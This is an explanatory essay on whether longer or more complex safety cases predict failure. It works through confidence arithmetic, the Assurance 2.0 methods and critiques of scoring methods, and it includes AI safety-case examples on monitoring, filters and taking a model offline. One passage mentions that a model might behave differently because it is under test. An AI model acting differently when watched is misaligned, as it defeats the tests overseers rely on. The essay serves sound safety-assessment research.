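# Does the complexity of a safety argument predict that it will fail?

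## What counts as a complex safety argument, and what counts as failure

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence behind it, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft, and since 2024 researchers have drafted them for advanced AI models. A safety case differs from a stack of test reports because its authors have to set out their reasoning. Technical standards generally list only the evidence that a manufacturer must produce, as Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, points out, and leave the claim and the argument unstated. (An assurance case is the same thing with a wider scope, covering security and other properties besides safety.)

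Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, broadly supports the method, but he calls the arguments "typically huge" and warns that people may be unable to assess them reliably. Some critics suspect that a long or elaborate safety case is more likely to be wrong than a short one. Testing that suspicion takes care, because "complexity" can refer to several properties of an argument and "failure" to two different events.

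### A small example

Suppose a company wants to sell access to a small language model that writes computer code. Its staff write a safety case. The conclusion, or top-level claim, is that selling access poses no unacceptable cyber risk. (In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal for AI, Buhl and colleagues treat "safe enough" and "does not pose unacceptable risk" as the same thing.) Three subclaims, meaning claims that support a claim above them, stand under it:

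- The model does not enable beginners to carry out attacks that they could not manage without it. The evidence is a trial with 60 volunteers. Half of them had the model, and both halves did equally badly.
- The model does not help experts find software flaws faster. The evidence is a timed comparison with 12 professionals.
- The model cannot carry out an attack on its own. The evidence is that it failed all 20 exercises on a practice network.

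The step from these subclaims to the conclusion works only if they cover every way the model could add to cyber risk. That condition is a sideclaim, which is something that must be true for a step of the argument to be sound. In Rushby's aviation example, engineers who show that a component is safe in the air, on the ground and in the transition between the two must also assume that the aircraft has no other mode of operation.

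A reviewer might object that the volunteers had the model for one afternoon, while a real attacker would have months. This is a defeater, a specific doubt that, if it stands, undermines a claim or a step of the argument. If the company can't answer it, the claim about beginners loses its support, and so does the conclusion. Rushby compares defeaters in an argument to hazards in a system and recommends that reviewers look for them step by step.

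No safety case is a proof, so reviewers can only believe its claims to some degree. A reviewer's confidence in a claim is the probability they assign to its being true, and their doubt is one minus that probability. A reviewer who is 95 percent confident that the model does not help beginners has 5 percent doubt.

### From reactors to language models

British nuclear engineers began writing safety cases for their designs after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and 1965 legislation made them compulsory. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulators should set goals instead of prescribing methods. Offshore oil kept an older permit system until 1988, when an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The public inquiry made 106 recommendations. *Are Safety Cases past their sell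 by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) recounts that the first was for operators to submit a safety case for each installation. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists rail, defence, aviation and medical devices among the other fields that have adopted the practice. The form of safety cases changed because of software. In the late 1970s British engineers had to assess an American reactor design with a computer-based shutdown system, but had no good way to fit computers into the usual narrative. They therefore asked for an explicit argument from the evidence to the safety goals. By the 1990s engineers were drawing such arguments as diagrams of claims and evidence, whose elements critics could count.

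Safety cases moved into AI in 2024. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the move to two proposals, by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues, for safety cases about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks. OpenAI followed on 28 September 2026 with guidelines for training frontier models. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

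### Six measures of complexity

A person who calls a safety case complex may have any of these in mind:

- the number of pages
- the number of claims
- the length of the longest chain, counted in steps from a piece of evidence up to the top-level claim
- the number of claims that must all hold for the conclusion to have support
- the number of lines of support, a line of support (or leg) being a separate body of argument and evidence for the same claim
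- the difficulty of checking, meaning the time, access and expertise that a competent outsider would need to find a flaw

These can differ completely. Suppose the coding company's safety case fills 40 pages and is a conjunctive argument, meaning that its conclusion has support only if every one of its claims holds. Rushby takes this to be the normal form of a step in a safety case, where a claim is true only if all the subclaims under it are true.

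A rival company with a similar model also writes 40 pages for the same top-level claim, but argues that each of three safeguards would be enough by itself. It claims that the model lacks the skill to help with a serious attack, that a filter stops attackers from getting help, and that staff watch customers' accounts and close an attacker's account before any damage is done. Each claim heads a leg of the argument and rests on a chain of two more claims. For example, the claim that the filter stops attackers rests on the claim that it recognises nearly all the harmful requests customers send, which rests on the claim that it recognises nearly all the harmful requests hired testers write. This is a layered argument, meaning one that rests on several safeguards or lines of support, so that one of them may fail without the conclusion failing.

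| Measure | Conjunctive case | Layered case |
|---|---|---|
| Pages | 40 | 40 |
| Claims, with the top-level claim and the sideclaim | 5 | 10 |
| Steps in the longest chain | 2 | 4 |
| Claims below the top that must all hold | 4 | 3, in any one leg |
| Lines of support | 1 | 3 |
| What a checker needs | Access to the model, to rerun three sets of tests | The model, the filter, the account records, and an understanding of how they interact |

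The layered case is twice as complex as the conjunctive case if complexity is measured by the number of claims. Yet it still holds if two of its three lines of support fail, while the conjunctive case fails if any one of its claims is false. However, a single fault may defeat several of the layered case's safeguards or lines of support at once. For example, an intruder who stole an administrator's password could switch off both the filter and the account monitoring. Engineers call such a fault a common cause, and a reader can't find it by counting claims, safeguards or lines of support.

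The label on an argument may not show how its claims connect, so readers have to work that out for themselves. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, also uses the word "legs" in *Safety cases*, its June 2026 guide for inspectors. The guide's examples are arguments for sound design, sound construction and sound operation. A reactor presumably needs all three, so these legs are parts of a conjunctive argument, despite the name. The guide also reproduces a warning by the safety engineer Tim Kelly that nobody can judge an argument's quality by the number of nodes in its diagram.

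A safety argument can become easier or harder to check even when its content stays the same. Hawkins observes that safety cases often mix arguments about risk (this hazard is under control because of that valve) with arguments about confidence (the people who tested the valve were competent). The result is a large and often rambling argument in which readers struggle to find the main line of reasoning. He recommends writing the two separately and linking them at marked points. Doing only this would make the case much easier to review while hardly changing the number of claims.

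### Two kinds of failure

An argument failure is a flaw that removes the support for the conclusion. A safety failure happens when the system causes the harm that the argument was meant to rule out. Either can occur without the other.

The best outcome is a sound argument for a system that does no harm. A flawed argument can also precede a disaster, as with the safety case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Nimrod, remembered the safety case for its "large amount of paper".

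The mixed combinations make it harder to collect evidence. Suppose the objection about the volunteers' single afternoon is correct and the company never answers it, but the model is too weak to help anybody. The argument has then failed, but the system is safe, and nobody will discover the flaw from experience because nothing goes wrong. Civil aviation offers a milder, real example. In 2015, Rushby judged airliners extraordinarily safe and the established practices for assuring their software effective, but added that "we do not really know why they are effective". The guidelines for that software contained 71 objectives and no explicit rationale for them. The argument there was missing rather than bad, but in both cases the system's safety does not depend on a written argument.

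A system can also fail when its safety argument had no flaw. If a hundred companies each deploy a system with 99 percent confidence that it is safe, and that figure is accurate for each system, we should still expect about one safety failure.

Hawkins draws a related distinction between two kinds of challenge. A rebuttal is evidence that a claim is false, such as records of a breakdown that someone said could not happen. An undercutting challenge gives a reason to doubt that the support establishes the claim, though the claim may still be true. Most problems that reviewers find by reading a safety case are of the second kind. A high rate of them would show that safety cases are poor arguments, but showing that the systems are dangerous would take further evidence.

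### What a prediction would require

To show that complexity predicts failure, a researcher would need a sample of safety arguments that weren't chosen for their notoriety, a consistent measure of complexity, and a record of which arguments failed under a stated definition of failure. All of these are scarce. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found almost no research on whether safety cases work, and attributed this partly to a lack of public examples and controlled studies. A NASA contractor report by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) drew on a range of industries and presented twelve examples. Safety failures are so rare in aviation and nuclear power that a sample of twelve arguments from those fields would probably include none that failed.

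The researcher would also have to allow for regulators asking for longer safety cases when systems are dangerous and complicated. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems Part 1 Requirements* (2004), since withdrawn from active use, required contractors to match the detail of their analysis to the system's potential risk and complexity. ONR likewise expects evidence in proportion to the risk and to the complexity of the case. Long safety cases would therefore correlate with accidents even if their length did no harm.

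A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that half of 1,000 systems are low-hazard and half are high-hazard, and that a long safety case halves the rate of safety failure in each group.

| | Short safety cases | Long safety cases |
|---|---|---|
| Low-hazard systems | 18 failures in 450 (4%) | 1 failure in 50 (2%) |
| High-hazard systems | 10 failures in 50 (20%) | 45 failures in 450 (10%) |
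| All systems | 28 failures in 500 (5.6%) | 46 failures in 500 (9.2%) |

Across both groups combined, systems with long safety cases fail more often, even though length reduced failures within each group. An insurer who knew only the page counts would be right to charge more for systems with long cases, but a developer who shortened a case to make a system safer would make it less safe. Whether complexity predicts failure therefore depends on what else we know, and the useful question is whether it still helps predict failure once we know how hazardous the system is.

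Correcting for hazard is difficult in practice. Habli and colleagues note that researchers cannot control the type of system or the setting in which engineers develop it, since no management would pay to assure the same system twice for an experiment. Counting flaws in the argument is also misleading, because a case with 200 claims gives reviewers more places to find fault than one with 20, so the count will rise with size even if every claim is equally reliable. It is better to record whether the top-level claim lost its support.

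Length can also be a sign of care. If the coding company answers the objection about the single afternoon by running a three-month trial, its safety case gains several pages and at least one claim, and becomes more trustworthy. Hawkins's method has writers look for challenges at each level of the argument and deal with them before moving to the level below. According to 卜's article on a Chinese financial news site, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's guidelines require a dissent report from outside the training team and a reply to it. Feakins and colleagues add that safety cases are sometimes long because they cover a system's whole life and analyse its components as well as the whole system.

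Other pages are less necessary. ONR warns its inspectors about "bureaucratic length", which includes detail that consultants supply to justify an invoice. Excessive caution also adds pages. *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases*, the Nuclear Institute's guide for the British nuclear industry, discusses engineers who estimate a radiation dose well above its likely value to be on the safe side. It lists a larger and more complex safety case than expected as one symptom of overdoing this. A page count doesn't distinguish any of these pages from the ones a dangerous system needs.

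## How confidence falls as claims are joined

Of the measures of complexity, the number of claims that must all hold is the most clearly connected with failure. How much each extra claim lowers confidence in the argument depends on how sure a reviewer is of that claim and on whether the claims tend to fail together.

### Two rules for a conjunctive argument

Suppose a reviewer is 95 percent confident in each of the four claims (three subclaims and a sideclaim) below the top of the coding company's safety case.

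For any two claims A and B, the probability that both are true is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B in the cases where A is true:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Two claims are independent if learning that one is true does not change the reviewer's confidence in the other. The last term is then P(B), and the confidences multiply. This product rule extends to any number of independent claims, so the reviewer's confidence that all four hold is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 81 percent.

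Independence is a strong assumption. The same staff may have run all three of the company's tests, and a careless team would probably spoil more than one. The sum-of-doubts rule doesn't require independence. A conjunction is false if at least one of its claims is false, so its probability of being false can't exceed the sum of the doubts. The sum double-counts cases in which two claims are false, so it may be too high but never too low. Four doubts of 5 percent add up to 20 percent, which leaves the reviewer with at least 80 percent confidence however the claims are related. If the doubts add up to more than 100 percent, the rule gives a minimum confidence of zero. Mathematicians call the minimum given by this rule the Fréchet lower bound.

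A conjunction also can't be more probable than its least probable claim, so the reviewer's confidence that all four claims are true can be at most 95 percent. It would be close to that if the claims were either all true or all false, for example because they all depended on the honesty of one test manager. A shared source of error therefore lowers confidence in a conjunction less than several separate sources would, but it greatly weakens an argument in which one line of support is meant to back up another.

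The table gives confidence in the conclusion by the product rule, with the sum-of-doubts floor in brackets.

| Claims that must all hold | Each at 90% | Each at 95% | Each at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72.9% (70%) | 85.7% (85%) | 97.0% (97%) |
| 7 | 47.8% (30%) | 69.8% (65%) | 93.2% (93%) |
| 20 | 12.2% (0%) | 35.8% (0%) | 81.8% (80%) |
| 50 | 0.5% (0%) | 7.7% (0%) | 60.5% (50%) |

The two rules give nearly the same result when the total doubt is small. Confidence drops steeply down each column, which is the drop that concerns critics of long safety cases. But an argument with 50 claims at 99 percent confidence each has higher overall confidence than one with seven claims at 90 percent each.

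Real safety cases have several levels, with subclaims resting on further subclaims. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) offered reviewers both rules and tried them on an argument of this kind. (Robin Bloomfield is a safety researcher at City, University of London, and Assurance 2.0 is the pair's method for building and assessing safety cases.) They took a step with three subclaims and a sideclaim, all at 99 percent confidence, and stacked such steps. The product rule gives 96 percent after one level, 85 percent after two, 53 percent after three and 8 percent after four. (They print 52 and 7 percent for the last two because they rounded along the way.) A four-level argument of this sort has 256 items at the bottom. The levels themselves don't affect the result, because the 256 numbers have the same product however they are grouped.

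Airliners have excellent safety records, even though their safety arguments are far larger than this. Bloomfield and Rushby give two reasons why a system can have a good record when calculated confidence is low. An aircraft's control system repeats its calculations many times a second and usually has backups, so it often corrects the effects of a small fault within a few cycles. Later experience can also justify more confidence than reviewers had when they approved the design. Also, a fault does not cause an accident on every use. If reviewers have 90 percent confidence that a system has no dangerous fault, and a faulty system would fail once in 100 uses, the probability of failure on a given use is 10 percent of 1 percent, or one in 1,000.

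### A claim about shutting down an AI model in seven days

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied the two rules to part of a published template for an AI safety case about cyber misuse. The part they chose supports the claim that a developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline. There are three subclaims:

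- Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day.
- Staff update the safety case within five days of the detection.
- The model goes offline within one day of the top-level claim becoming false.

Each subclaim rests on a body of evidence and on a sideclaim about where that evidence came from. Another sideclaim supports the step that joins the three subclaims, which makes seven components. For 95 percent confidence in the seven-day claim, each component would need 99.27 percent confidence by the product rule or 99.29 percent by the sum of doubts. Barrett and colleagues thought such confidence extremely hard to reach for any claim about how new attacks will unfold. The fragment is only a small part of the whole safety case, so in practice the required figures would be higher.

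They also ran the calculation forwards with illustrative numbers. They assigned 60 percent confidence to the evidence for detection and 80 percent to its sideclaim, which gave 48 percent for detection. Revision came to 81 percent and removal to 56 percent. The product of the three is about 22 percent. The doubts of 52, 19 and 44 percent add up to 115 percent, so the sum-of-doubts rule gives zero confidence. Including the sideclaim on the joining step, at 80 percent, lowers the product to 17 percent.

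Nobody measured the inputs, so the 22 percent is not evidence about any actual developer. The calculation is more useful for comparing possible improvements. Barrett and colleagues considered two defeaters: past attacks of new types had gone unnoticed for weeks, and managers under pressure might keep a model running. They supposed that answering the one about detection would raise the final figure from 17 to 25 percent, and that answering the one about managers would raise it only to 20. A safety team with time for one investigation would have a reason to choose detection.

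The 22 percent figure may also be a floor, because the subclaims together guarantee the conclusion, but the conclusion can still be true when one of them is false. For example, the three time limits add up to seven days, so the developer would still meet the deadline if detection took two days and revision only three. Barrett and colleagues note that a quick revision would leave more time for the shutdown, but neither rule accounts for this.

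They object more broadly that both rules tend to give a thorough safety case a lower score than a careless one, because any added claim that is less than certain lowers the result.

### Bloomfield and Rushby's new method

In December 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby, who invented Assurance 2.0, withdrew their general support for both rules. They wrote in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) that the rules always give very low confidence at the top of the tree and are "largely indifferent to its shape". They argue that the calculation should depend on why the engineer divided a claim into subclaims. They treat each subclaim as eliminating some of the situations in which the main claim would be false, and ask how the eliminated situations overlap.

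Suppose engineers test a program for unreachable code, which gives 95 percent confidence that it has none, and also analyse its text without running it, which gives 90 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby call these subclaims diverse. Any unreachable code would have to escape both methods, so if they miss things independently, the two doubts can be multiplied. Five percent of 10 percent is 0.5 percent, which raises confidence to 99.5 percent.

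Other subclaims partition the risk, so that each covers a separate share of it. Confidence in the conclusion is then the average of the confidences in the subclaims, weighted by those shares. In one example, one hazard accounts for 60 percent of the risk, a second for 30 percent and everything else for 10 percent. Confidence in the three subclaims is 90, 95 and 80 percent respectively, so confidence in the conclusion is 90.5 percent.

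A subclaim is contained in another if it rules out only situations that the other already rules out. It adds nothing, and the conclusion gets the higher of the two confidences. Subclaims are cumulative if each depends on the success of the ones before it, as a shutdown depends on somebody first noticing the attack. Their confidences are multiplied, and each is estimated assuming that the earlier steps succeeded.

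Bloomfield and Rushby apply all of these to three subclaims held at 90, 85 and 80 percent:

| Relation between the subclaims | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, relation unknown (sum of doubts) | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 0.55 |
| All needed, independent (product) | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 0.612 |
| Cumulative | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Partitioned, equal shares | (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80) ÷ 3 | 0.85 |
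| Partitioned, shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Contained | the highest of the three | 0.90 |
| Diverse | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | 0.997 |

In the cumulative row, 0.89 is confidence in the second subclaim if the first is true, and 0.95 is confidence in the third if the first two are. Every row matches the published figures except the one with unequal shares, where Bloomfield and Rushby print 0.865 but their formula gives 0.86. Swapping the last two confidences gives 0.865 and matches the order in which they list the subclaims, so the formula probably contains an error.

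With the same three inputs, doubt ranges from 0.3 percent to 45 percent, a factor of 150. The table covers different kinds of argument rather than pessimistic and optimistic estimates of one quantity. If all three subclaims must be true, confidence can't exceed 80 percent, the confidence in the least certain subclaim, however the subclaims are related. The last four rows exceed that limit because they are for arguments whose conclusion can be true even if a subclaim is false. Before choosing a formula, the reviewer therefore has to decide what happens to the conclusion when a subclaim is false.

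Confidences are easy to combine wrongly in a partitioned argument. Suppose the coding company's next attack has a 60 percent chance of coming from a beginner, a 30 percent chance of coming from an expert and a 10 percent chance of coming from the model acting alone. In the hazard example, the reviewer's confidence that the model would contribute nothing was 90, 95 and 80 percent for these three kinds of attack. The reviewer can therefore be 90.5 percent confident, the weighted average, that the model will contribute nothing to the next attack, but at most 80 percent confident that it would contribute nothing to any of the three kinds. "No unacceptable cyber risk" could mean either, and a company that wanted a higher number would be tempted to use the average.

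When two diverse subclaims support a conclusion, Bloomfield and Rushby accept it only if reviewers have judged both subclaims sound, yet they calculate confidence as if either one would be enough. They acknowledge that this departs from ordinary probabilistic logic. Their defence is that they use logic to decide whether an argument is acceptable, and probability only to measure how strongly to believe it once it has been accepted.

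The new method changes almost nothing for the seven-day claim. Bloomfield and Rushby classify detection, revision and removal as cumulative, and they read the original estimates as conditional on the success of the earlier steps. For three such subclaims the product is exact, so the 22 percent stands. (Joe Carlsmith's six-step estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe is also a product of conditional probabilities.) Bloomfield and Rushby keep the old rules for cases like this one and as a supplementary check, since a rule that is highly sensitive to one weak subclaim can help reviewers find it.

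### What happens when someone writes down an assumption

The complaint that the rules punish thoroughness needs closer examination because writing down another assumption has two different effects.

A reviewer who has not thought of the objection about the volunteers' single afternoon might have 95 percent confidence that the company's model does not help beginners. That figure relies on an unwritten assumption, namely that an afternoon was long enough. A colleague points this out, and the reviewer thinks the assumption 80 percent likely. If it is true, the original 95 percent is right. If it is false, the trial is poor evidence, but the model may be too weak to help anyone regardless, and the reviewer puts that at 60 percent. Overall confidence in the claim is then:

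0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.88

Now the company adds the assumption to its safety case as a sideclaim. The product rule multiplies 0.80 by 0.95 and gives 0.76.

The fall from 95 to 88 percent corrects the reviewer's mistake of treating a doubtful assumption as certain, which the shorter argument made easy to do. The model has not changed in the further fall to 76 percent, which comes from the product rule giving the claim no credit for cases in which the assumption is false. The remaining 24 percent is the doubt about whether the argument's support is intact, because the product rule estimates the probability of argument failure rather than safety failure. The doubt about whether the model helps beginners is only 12 percent.

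The same effect occurs in Bloomfield and Rushby's new method, which still multiplies by confidence in the sideclaim. In their example of testing and code analysis, they suppose that a reviewer has 90 percent confidence in the sideclaim that the two methods are diverse and independent enough. Multiplying 99.5 percent by 90 percent gives 89.55 percent. That is less than the 95 percent from testing alone, so by this calculation the engineers would have a stronger case without the code analysis. But the test results still support 95 percent confidence even if code analysis adds nothing. Using 99.5 percent if the sideclaim holds and 95 percent if it doesn't gives a weighted average of about 99 percent.

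Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, propose labelling claims true, false or uncertain instead of using these numbers. If the justification for the step supporting a claim fails, they label the claim uncertain rather than false. They mention a numerical version that would give such a claim a probability of 50 percent, but advise against it because probabilities suggest more precision than the underlying knowledge can support. Under their scheme, a single uncertain claim can leave the whole conclusion uncertain, whether the argument has three claims or 50. They regard that as a reason to work further on the argument.

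Leaving assumptions out of a safety argument raises its score. An argument might conclude that a model is safe from the single subclaim that tests found nothing dangerous. If a reviewer has 95 percent confidence in the tests, the argument appears to deserve 95 percent too. But it works only if the tests covered the right dangers, the testers were competent, the model did not behave differently because it was under test, customers will use the version that the company tested, and nobody will later make it more capable. If the reviewer also has 95 percent confidence in each of those five assumptions, and all six claims are independent, multiplying the probabilities gives 74 percent. A rival who wrote out all six claims would have a longer safety case and a lower score, although both conclusions depend on the same facts. Bloomfield and Rushby make the general point that if the premises of a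 step strongly suggest its conclusion without guaranteeing it, the step must be missing a premise that would guarantee the conclusion.

An author can also shorten an argument by moving part of it into another document. In a teaching example by Michael Holloway, a safety researcher at NASA, a teenager called Jon asks his father whether his friend Tim may drive him to a game, and the father wants to see an assurance case that Tim is a safe driver. Holloway's argument covers Tim's legal qualifications, his accident record, his reputation and anything in his life that might be distracting him. Bloomfield and Rushby would put the reasons for choosing those four topics in a separate "theory of driving safety by young men", written and checked by specialists, and have the argument cite it. There is good reason to do this, since specialists can judge accident statistics better than Jon's father can.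 But the shorter argument the father reads still depends on just as much, some of it in a document he may never read.

Dividing a claim into more parts can even increase confidence. For less critical aircraft software, the aviation guidelines let engineers check the code directly against a general statement of what it must do. For more critical software, they require a detailed specification in between, so that engineers make two smaller comparisons instead of one large one. If an engineer had 90 percent confidence in the single comparison but 97 percent in each of the smaller ones, confidence in the longer argument would be higher, at about 94 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that larger arguments would be weaker if all else were equal, but all else is seldom equal, because the size of each step changes too. The earlier table keeps confidence per claim the same down each column, so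 it overstates how much confidence falls when a claim is divided. Experiments can test how well people adjust their confidence when someone divides a claim for them.

### Twelve ways of calculating confidence

The dispute over which formula to use is older than AI safety cases. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, written for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016; journal version 2017) examined 12 published methods. Five use Bayesian belief networks, which diagram how claims depend on one another and attach a probability to each. Six use Dempster–Shafer theory or a related theory, in which an assessor gives separate scores for how much the evidence supports a claim, how much it counts against the claim and how much it leaves undecided. One uses weighted averages.

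For most of these methods, the inventors had shown only that the method gave a plausible answer in one example. Graydon and Holloway found empirical tests of only two. In one, 31 master's students assessed simple arguments, and the method's answers differed from theirs by roughly one step on a verbal scale, about as much as the students' own answers varied when they assessed the same argument twice. But the researchers had used the students' answers to set up the method. The other test surveyed 21 safety experts on whether the method would lead to more accurate assessments, but did not measure accuracy itself. Thirteen agreed that it would, and eight had no view either way.

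Graydon and Holloway then altered one or two features of the examples that the methods' inventors had published, and recalculated. Nine of the 12 methods gave implausible results for at least one altered example. The published papers on the other three contained no example that the pair could reproduce or usefully alter.

One of their counterexamples concerns a method that Ayoub and colleagues published in 2013. A system has 21 hazards. Engineers have used formal proofs to show that they eliminated 20 of them, and the evidence for each scores 0.8 for sufficiency. The last hazard scores 0.815. The method takes an average with equal weights, so the argument as a whole scores 0.801. Now suppose somebody discovers that the engineers typed the wrong premises into the proof software for hazard 20. That proof is worthless, and its score drops to 0.05. The new average is:

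(19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) ÷ 21 = 0.765

Nobody has shown that the engineers dealt with hazard 20, yet the overall score has hardly moved, and the argument still passes. The same happens, with a score of 0.777, if the proof is good but operating records show that hazard 21 is occurring far more often than the safety case allows.

Graydon and Holloway next merged hazards 1 to 19 into a single broad hazard, keeping the system and the evidence the same. They report that the score falls to 0.079 and that the argument now fails. That figure is wrong because it comes from dividing by 21 when only three hazards are left. Dividing by three gives 0.555, with little left uncertain, and the argument would still pass the test they were using. A weaker version of their point still holds, because how an engineer groups the hazards should not move the score from 0.765 to 0.555.

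Multiplying has the opposite fault. Graydon and Holloway tried a method that resembles the product rule on a system with 20 hazards. The assessor was certain that the engineers had dealt with four of the hazards, had very high confidence about 13 and high confidence about three. The method gave very low confidence in the system's safety. It gave the same result for a second system, with almost no evidence about one hazard and certainty about the other 19. A regulator who set the pass mark high enough to reject the second system would also reject the first, where the assessor had only small doubts.

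Bloomfield and Rushby answer that reviewers using Assurance 2.0 would never reach the calculation in the case of the worthless proof. The reviewers first decide whether each claim is true and each step valid, and they look for defeaters. They would reject the claim about hazard 20 and stop until somebody had repaired the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby think most of the other methods go wrong by using one number to measure both whether an argument is sound and how strong it is. They agree with the criticism of multiplication and give it as their reason for abandoning the product as a general rule.

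This answers the extreme examples well, since a competent reviewer would reject a claim with a score of 0.05. It is less helpful for claims in the middle of the range. Bloomfield and Rushby apply their new calculation to the seven-day claim even though the detection claim has only 48 percent confidence, which makes it more likely false than true. Under their own procedure, the reviewers should have stopped there. Reviewers still have to judge how much confidence they need before calling a claim true, so some of the difficulty has moved from the formula to the check that comes before it.

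Bloomfield and Rushby are also too quick to dismiss the objection that average confidence depends on how subclaims are grouped. In their example, an argument has one subclaim at 95 percent confidence and one at 50 percent, so the average is 72.5 percent. Replacing the stronger subclaim with ten smaller ones, each at 95 percent, raises the average to 90.9 percent. They call the example contrived and say that confidence in each smaller subclaim would be lower because each has less evidence behind it. Their own method allows a simpler reply, because it weights subclaims by their share of the risk. If the original subclaim covered half the risk, the ten replacements cover a twentieth each, and the average is still 72.5 percent. The problem comes from equal weights, and Graydon and Holloway noted that every published example of an argument over hazards with stated weights had used equal weights.

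The example also shows how much the effect of length depends on the formula. Under the product rule, the two original subclaims give 47.5 percent confidence, and replacing one of them with ten lowers it to 30 percent. With equal weights, the same change raises confidence by 18 points. A finding that longer safety cases earn more or less confidence may therefore reflect only the formula used to calculate it.

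To find out which calculations deserve trust, Graydon and Holloway suggested collecting past safety arguments, calculating confidence in each, and seeing whether the systems with higher scores had fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby did not attempt such a study, and they support the new method with derivations and worked examples.

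## Flaws in the argument itself, and what extra lines of support add

The calculations so far start from doubts that a reviewer has noticed. A safety argument can also contain a mistake that nobody has noticed, so no sideclaim covers it. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) works out how much such mistakes matter for very unlikely disasters, such as a physics experiment that destroys the Earth.

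### A one-in-a-billion risk

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is right only if the report's argument is sound. Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X given A). Suppose a careful reader thinks the argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The second half of the formula then comes to one in a million, and the first half adds about one in a billion. The reader's probability is a thousand times higher than the report's, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

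P(not A) is the probability of an argument failure, and P(X) is the probability of a safety failure. P(X given not A), which links them, is the hardest term to estimate. Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running it, and 6.5 billion people were at risk, the probability of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. They supposed that the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, which they thought generous. The probability of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15 percent, and they knew of no argument for a figure that low.

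Correcting for a possible hidden flaw in the argument matters only when the stated risk is tiny. If a reviewer already has 5 percent doubt about a claim, as with the coding company's safety case, a further one in a thousand chance of a hidden flaw hardly changes the total. The correction would matter for a developer who claimed a one in a billion chance of catastrophe, as it does for the collider.

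### Does a longer argument contain more mistakes?

Ord and colleagues used retractions, the formal withdrawals of published papers, to estimate how often scientific arguments are flawed. Journals in a large medical database had retracted about six papers in 100,000. According to a statistical model, the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Journals usually retract a paper only if somebody finds a serious flaw, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher.

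This is a rate per paper, so it doesn't measure the effect of an argument's length. They address length when discussing the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some people feared that the collider would produce a particle that converted the planet into an exotic kind of matter. A 1999 paper used an argument of around 30 steps to put the risk at less than two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of an error, the argument would have about a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed.

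The one in 10,000 is illustrative, and the paper's evidence on arithmetic errors suggests a higher figure. Hospital staff get roughly 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, and Ord and colleagues think one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations is a reasonable guess for people who estimate risks.

They add that even one step with a one in 10,000 chance of error would outweigh the stated risk. Suppose again that a flaw would leave a one in a thousand chance of disaster. An argument with one such step would then carry a risk of about one in ten million from hidden error, 50 times the stated figure. With 30 steps, the risk would be about three in a million, 1,500 times the stated figure. A longer argument carries more risk, but even a short one can't support a claim of two in a billion.

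Researchers later found an omission in RHIC's safety argument. The argument relied on the Earth, the Moon and the stars having survived countless natural collisions of the same kind. In 2005, five years after RHIC started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it appears. They corrected the argument by adding reasoning about observers and a model of when planets form, and estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion per year. The new argument was longer and had more places to go wrong, but it no longer had the known flaw.

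Omissions can also make an argument look simpler than it should. In 1954 American scientists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield between four and eight megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Their model had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, which supplied most of the energy. Counting the steps in their calculation would not have revealed the omission.

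### A second line of support

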